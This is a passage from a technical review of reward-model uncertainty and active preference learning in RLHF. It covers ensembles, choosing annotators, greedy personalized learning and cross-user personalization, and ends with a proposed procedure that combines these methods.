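An ensemble of reward models can estimate both parts of the variance. If model $k$ predicts probability $p_k$, the average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ estimates the part due to disagreement and random error, and the variance of $p_k$ across models estimates the part due to lack of data. After the 2–2 vote, four models might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.05. After the 200–200 vote, they might predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, which have a variance of 0.00025. The information-directed rule that Asghari and colleagues use selects pairs by the variance across models, so it would choose the prompt with four votes.

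But models that share a starting point can all make the same confident mistake. Their scores can also differ even when they predict the same preference. If one model scores two responses at 10 and another scores both at 0, both models predict a tie, but the standard deviation of each response's score is large. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls scores towards zero.

The spread in distributional preference learning estimates the variance that would remain even with unlimited data. When the models in an ensemble predict similar wide spreads, this suggests lasting disagreement among annotators or persistent random error. If the predicted spreads differ widely between models, the estimate is very unreliable.

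The researchers behind *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating the lack of data:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the language model itself;
- a DPO-trained model with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network for each prediction;
- a Bayesian linear head, which keeps a distribution over the weights of one linear reward.

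Each method gave each response a score and an interval around it. A prediction counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. The researchers ranked the methods by how much more often they were confident when right than when wrong. They trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small networks did much better on a model already trained to predict preferences than on a general-purpose model, where they fell behind the other two methods. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, though not on UltraFeedback. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

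The Bayesian head is the clearest example of an estimate that doesn't reflect a split among annotators. The version tested adds up the feature differences between compared responses without using the votes. With one feature, differences of one unit and a regularisation constant of 1, its uncertainty after $n$ comparisons is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. This is 0.45 after four comparisons and 0.05 after 400, however the votes split.

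The study did not include models with a mean and a spread, and did not use any of the estimates to choose comparisons or train a policy. Its test set, RewardBench, marks one response in each pair as better. The results therefore do not show whether these estimates can distinguish a shortage of labels from disagreement among annotators in practice.

### Choosing whom to ask

A program that explores can also choose which annotator to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) give each annotator a cost and their own consistency $\alpha$, the measure of reliability used earlier to define distortion. At each step, the program either acts on what it has learned so far or pays an annotator to compare two items.

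In one of their examples, the program recommends conferences to someone who values three types of paper at 8, 5 and 1. It can consult three professors with consistencies of 0, 0.01 and 50. When two types differ in value by 3, the professor with a consistency of 0.01 picks the better one 51 per cent of the time, and the one with a consistency of 50 almost always does. The program decides when to ask, and whom, by simulating possible sequences of future steps. Freedman and colleagues report that this did better than either asking only during a fixed initial period or asking without choosing a particular annotator. They kept the problem small enough for exact calculation. They also drew the pairs to compare at random, so the method chooses the annotator but not the question.

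Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both which conversations to label and which annotators label them. Annotators can be more consistent on some topics than on others. For example, a lawyer may judge legal answers well but music recommendations badly. If $g$ is the reward gap between responses $a$ and $b$, an annotator with consistency $\alpha$ on the topic chooses $a$ with probability $p = \sigma(\alpha g)$.

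To measure how much one answer reveals about $g$, let $y$ be 1 if the annotator chooses $a$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $g$ is $\alpha(y-p)$. Its variance is the Fisher information,

$$I = \alpha^2\,p(1-p).$$

| Reward gap | Consistency | Chance of choosing the better response | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.79 |
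| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

The more consistent annotator's answer carries over three times as much information as the other's for the small gap, but less than a quarter as much for the large one. This is because the more consistent annotator almost always chooses the better response at a large gap, whether it is 3 or 4. If an annotator makes occasional mistakes, we can estimate the size of the gap from how often they occur. Setting the derivative of $I$ with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $\alpha g \approx 2.4$ for the most informative annotator, who chooses the better response about 92 per cent of the time.

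Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. They conclude that developers shouldn't ask only lawyers and judges to compare answers to legal questions. The proof supports this only to the extent that other people make more random errors, because the model doesn't represent non-lawyers who want a different kind of answer. The result also applies only when a developer wants to know how much better one response is than the other. If the developer only needs to know which is better, the more consistent annotator's answer is more useful, whether the difference in quality is small or large.

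A reward model has many weights to estimate, so the method has to spread information among them. Let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Each answer adds $I\,zz^\top$ to an information matrix $H$, and the method picks the comparison and annotator that most increase the determinant of $H$. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design, and it minimises the volume of the region that probably contains the true weights. The search is cheap because

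$$\det(H + I\,zz^\top) = \det(H)\,\big(1 + I\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big).$$

For example, suppose there are two features and the answers so far have supplied 9 units of information about practical detail and 1 unit about emotional support, so the determinant is 9. An answer that adds 0.79 units about practical detail raises it to 9.8, while one that adds 0.24 units about emotional support raises it to 11.1. The method would choose the second answer, though it adds less information, because it concerns the neglected feature. After each answer or batch of answers, the program refits the reward and searches again.

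Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, and on PRISM with 5,000 labels. For PRISM, they divided annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, and fitted a linear reward on frozen features from Gemma 7B. They used the reward to pick the best of the two to four recorded responses to each prompt, and averaged participants' ratings of the chosen responses, out of 100.

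| What the method selects | Estimation error, artificial data | Average rating, PRISM, batches of 50 | Average rating, PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The advantage is large on artificial data that fit the model's assumptions. On PRISM, choosing both the comparison and the annotator beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, which Liu and colleagues found statistically significant, but choosing only the comparison did worse than random selection. PRISM is also poorly suited to testing the choice of annotators, because no two participants judged the same pair.

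### Reliability is not the same as values

Both methods assume that annotators share one reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave differences in values to social choice theory. If annotators do want different things, these methods could stop querying those in the minority.

Suppose the fitted reward puts practical steps 0.5 above time off, and one annotator chooses time off nine times in ten. Consistency can't be negative in this model, so the best fit for that annotator is $\alpha = 0$, which means guessing at random. Their answers then carry no information, and the program gains nothing by asking them again. Allowing negative values would be worse, because the program would treat each of their choices of time off as evidence for practical steps.

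The remedy is to estimate uncertainty about each person's reward with one of the user-specific reward models described earlier. The same ensemble calculation then applies to a particular annotator's answer. We can extend the earlier example of Ana and Dev, who consistently chose opposite responses, by adding a new annotator, Eli.

| Annotator | Four models' predictions for practical steps | Average | Variance |
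|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.00005 |
| Dev | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Eli | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The pooled vote is evenly split. We would learn almost nothing from asking Ana or Dev again, but asking Eli would show which group he resembles and so help predict his other choices.

### When diverse users might replace a bonus

Differences between users might even make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies the earlier reward model $w_u^\top f(x,y)$, with shared features $f$ and personal weights $w_u$. In every round, a user arrives with a prompt, the current policy writes several responses and the user picks one. The learner then refits the features and all users' weights to every choice so far. The user's next policy maximises that user's estimated reward minus the usual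 KL penalty. Kang calls this greedy learning because it has no exploration bonus.

Regret here is the difference in value between a user's true favourite response and the one the learner ranks first. Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, $T$. The upper bounds for XPO and COPO grow with $\sqrt T$, although they measure regret differently.

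To define "diverse enough", Kang considers alternative explanations of the data. Suppose an alternative has almost the right weights but the wrong features, and let $g(x,y)$ be the error in the features, measured relative to its average over the reference model's responses. The error changes user $u$'s predicted reward by $w_u^\top g$. The average square of this change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\,g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big].$$

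If this average is zero, nobody's choices can reveal the error. Write $\tilde w_u$ for the alternative's weights. Kang's condition is

$$\liminf_{\delta\to 0}\;\inf\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\,g\big] : \|\tilde w_u-w_u\|\le\delta \text{ for all } u,\ \text{regret}\ge\varepsilon\Big\} > 0,$$

where the infimum also covers every reward the learner considers possible. In words, any alternative that would lead to worse recommendations must also predict some users' choices noticeably badly. The condition holds whenever $G$ has full rank, which means that the users' weights together span every feature.

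Suppose half the users care only about practical detail, with weights $(1,0)$, and half care only about emotional support, with weights $(0,1)$. Then $G$ is half the identity matrix. An error of 0.4 in the support feature gives an average of 0.08, so the error can be detected from the data. If the weights are instead $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, the average is zero, and the support feature could be completely wrong without any effect on users' choices.

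The theorem also relies on these assumptions:

- The users are a fixed, finite set, and their weights never change.
- The learner's set of possible rewards is compact (closed and bounded) and contains the true one, and rewards vary continuously with the features and weights.
- The learner finds the exact best fit in every round.
- Each user's favourite response to each prompt beats every other response by at least some fixed margin $\Delta$.

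The assumption of a margin is the hardest to accept with language models, since rewording a favourite answer usually produces one nearly as good. Kang suggests treating imperceptible differences as ties.

These assumptions appear to make the diversity condition redundant. An alternative that nearly violates it has almost the right weights and an average near zero, so it predicts each user's reward almost correctly. Its error is $w_u^\top g$ plus a term proportional to the error in the weights, and compactness and continuity make this small for every response, not just on average. Once every error is below $\Delta/2$, the alternative ranks the same response first as the true reward does and causes no regret. So nothing can violate the condition while the other assumptions hold. In the example with weights $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, the support feature may be wrong, but no user's favourite depends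 on it.

Kang also proves that regret grows at least in proportion to $\log T$ when the diversity condition fails, and concludes that the condition is necessary. If the argument above is right, the other assumptions rule out every case that this lower bound covers. Kang's theorem for offline data supports this reading, because it reaches a similar conclusion from the same assumptions without requiring diversity.

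Diversity matters more for people who join later, because they may care about a feature that the original users' choices never corrected. The theorem doesn't cover these people because it assumes a fixed set of users.

Kang's bound on total regret can also be enormous. When users compare pairs and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound grows with $e^{8/\beta}$, which exceeds $10^{34}$ for $\beta = 0.1$. Real regret may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a greedy learner finds good responses within a realistic number of rounds.

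Regret also counts only responses that the reference model can give, so a response with zero probability can't be anyone's favourite. A response that appears once in a million attempts does count, but explanations that differ only in how they value it have nearly the same average loss. The bound grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in loss, so greedy learning may still miss the rare answers that exploration bonuses are meant to find.

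Kang's simulation used ten artificial users, each with 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, and ran for 400,000 rounds at each of three values of $\beta$. Total regret rose early and then almost stopped rising. Between rounds 200,000 and 400,000, it increased from 40,630 to 40,902 in one run, by 11 in another and not at all in the third. But the procedure differed from the one in the theorem, because one response in each pair came from the current policy and the other was chosen at random from the 100, so even the worst response kept appearing. A language model has too many possible responses for random choices to cover them in this way. The simulation also had no exploration bonus and no group of similar users for comparison, so it shows that greedy learning can succeed but not that diversity was the reason.

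### Learning across users

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies new users directly. In its October 2026 benchmark, students arrive one at a time and ask a tutor 24 questions each. The tutor can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. For each question, the program shows answers in two styles and the student picks one. The aim is to minimise regret summed over both displayed answers, so a bad answer adds to the regret even if the program learns from showing it.

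Their method, CODuel, describes each student by seven weights: one for each style, and one for how closely the student's choices follow an automatic rating of which styles suit the question. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the weights of earlier students and uses this mixture as the starting estimate for each new student. The mixture always includes one broad component, in case a new student resembles none of the earlier ones. CODuel also checks the mixture on completed sessions and stops using it if it predicts choices no better than learning about each student from scratch.

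CODuel also accounts for how the responses it shows now affect regret on later questions. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two types of student. One values proofs at 1 and worked examples at 0, the other does the opposite, and both value a mixed style at 0.8. Showing the mixed style and proofs has an expected regret of 0.7. Showing proofs and worked examples raises this to 1.0 but identifies the student's type more reliably. If students have a consistency of 4, the extra information lowers expected regret by about 0.16 on each later question, which offsets the additional 0.3 after two questions.

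The table shows how much of the avoidable regret from showing random pairs each approach removed, on three sets of new students and topics.

| Approach | Eight new profiles | 350 combinations of traits | 350 combinations with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best of the other methods compared | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel without learning from earlier students | 30% | 27% | 28% |
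| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Learning from earlier students accounts for most of the advantage. Looking ahead reduced regret by only 0.5 per cent compared with always choosing the pair with the lowest expected regret, and the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the calculation leaves out what the program would learn from later questions anyway. The program must also show two different styles every time, so it explores to some extent even without looking ahead.

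Transfer between users can also do harm. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, using the mixture without the check raised regret by 13 per cent. With the check, CODuel did about as well as learning from scratch.

A language model, gpt-6-luna, played all the students. To check its judgements, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons themselves. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74 per cent of the time and the other's 73 per cent, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70 per cent of the time. Puech and colleagues have not tested the method with real students, and note that the style students prefer may not be the one that teaches them best. The method also leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It can learn which of six styles a student prefers, such as proofs, but it can't find new styles.

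### How much has been combined

None of these studies trains a language model on annotators' differing values while actively choosing both the comparisons and the annotators who label them.

| Study | Models differences in values | Chooses comparisons for what they reveal | Chooses annotators | Trains a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
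| Kang | Yes | No | No | No |
| Puech and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Asghari and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Puech and colleagues cite two other online methods that learn about individual users. UserAlign (2025) selects a response from a fixed pool, and T-POP (2026) uses a learned reward to steer the model as it writes. Both start from scratch with each user.

The parts could fit together in the following procedure, which nobody in the table has tested as a whole:

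1. **Start with shared questions.** Ask a varied group of annotators about the same small set of prompts, record who gave each answer, and ask some of them equivalent questions later. Community Alignment provides shared prompts and linked answers at scale, but its builders did not use them for active exploration.
2. **Fit several user-specific reward models.** Use their predictions to separate lack of data from disagreement for each annotator. CODuel keeps a comparable estimate of uncertainty for simulated students and six styles. *RewardUQ* tested ensembles on full language-model responses, but only with one shared reward.
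3. **Generate varied candidates.** Negatively correlated sampling helped when Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models for one simulated annotator at a time. Its effect on training with conflicting annotators is untested.
4. **Choose the comparison and the annotator together.** Pick the combination on which the models' predictions vary most, and skip questions where they agree that annotators will differ. Asghari and colleagues tested the selection of comparisons with a shared reward, and Liu and colleagues tested joint selection for differences in reliability. Joint selection for differences in values is untested.
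5. **Reserve some questions for every group.** Send a fixed share of comparisons to randomly chosen annotators, so that a poor early estimate can't exclude anyone for good. The random response in each of Kang's simulated pairs plays a similar part for responses, but none of these studies tests such a reserve for annotators.
6. **Update the policy for the chosen objective.** Brodkey and colleagues combined a guarantee for every group with comparisons collected during training, in simulations based on coffee ratings and model-written personas. Combining a group objective with active selection in a language model is untested.
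7. **Check the user models on new choices.** Return to a shared reward if they predict no better than it does. Puech and colleagues tested a similar check in simulation, with learning from scratch as the fallback.
8. **Stop when the remaining uncertainty is small.** For each group, stop asking about a pair when the models agree on how its members will vote, even if the vote is split. This rule is untested with annotators whose values differ.
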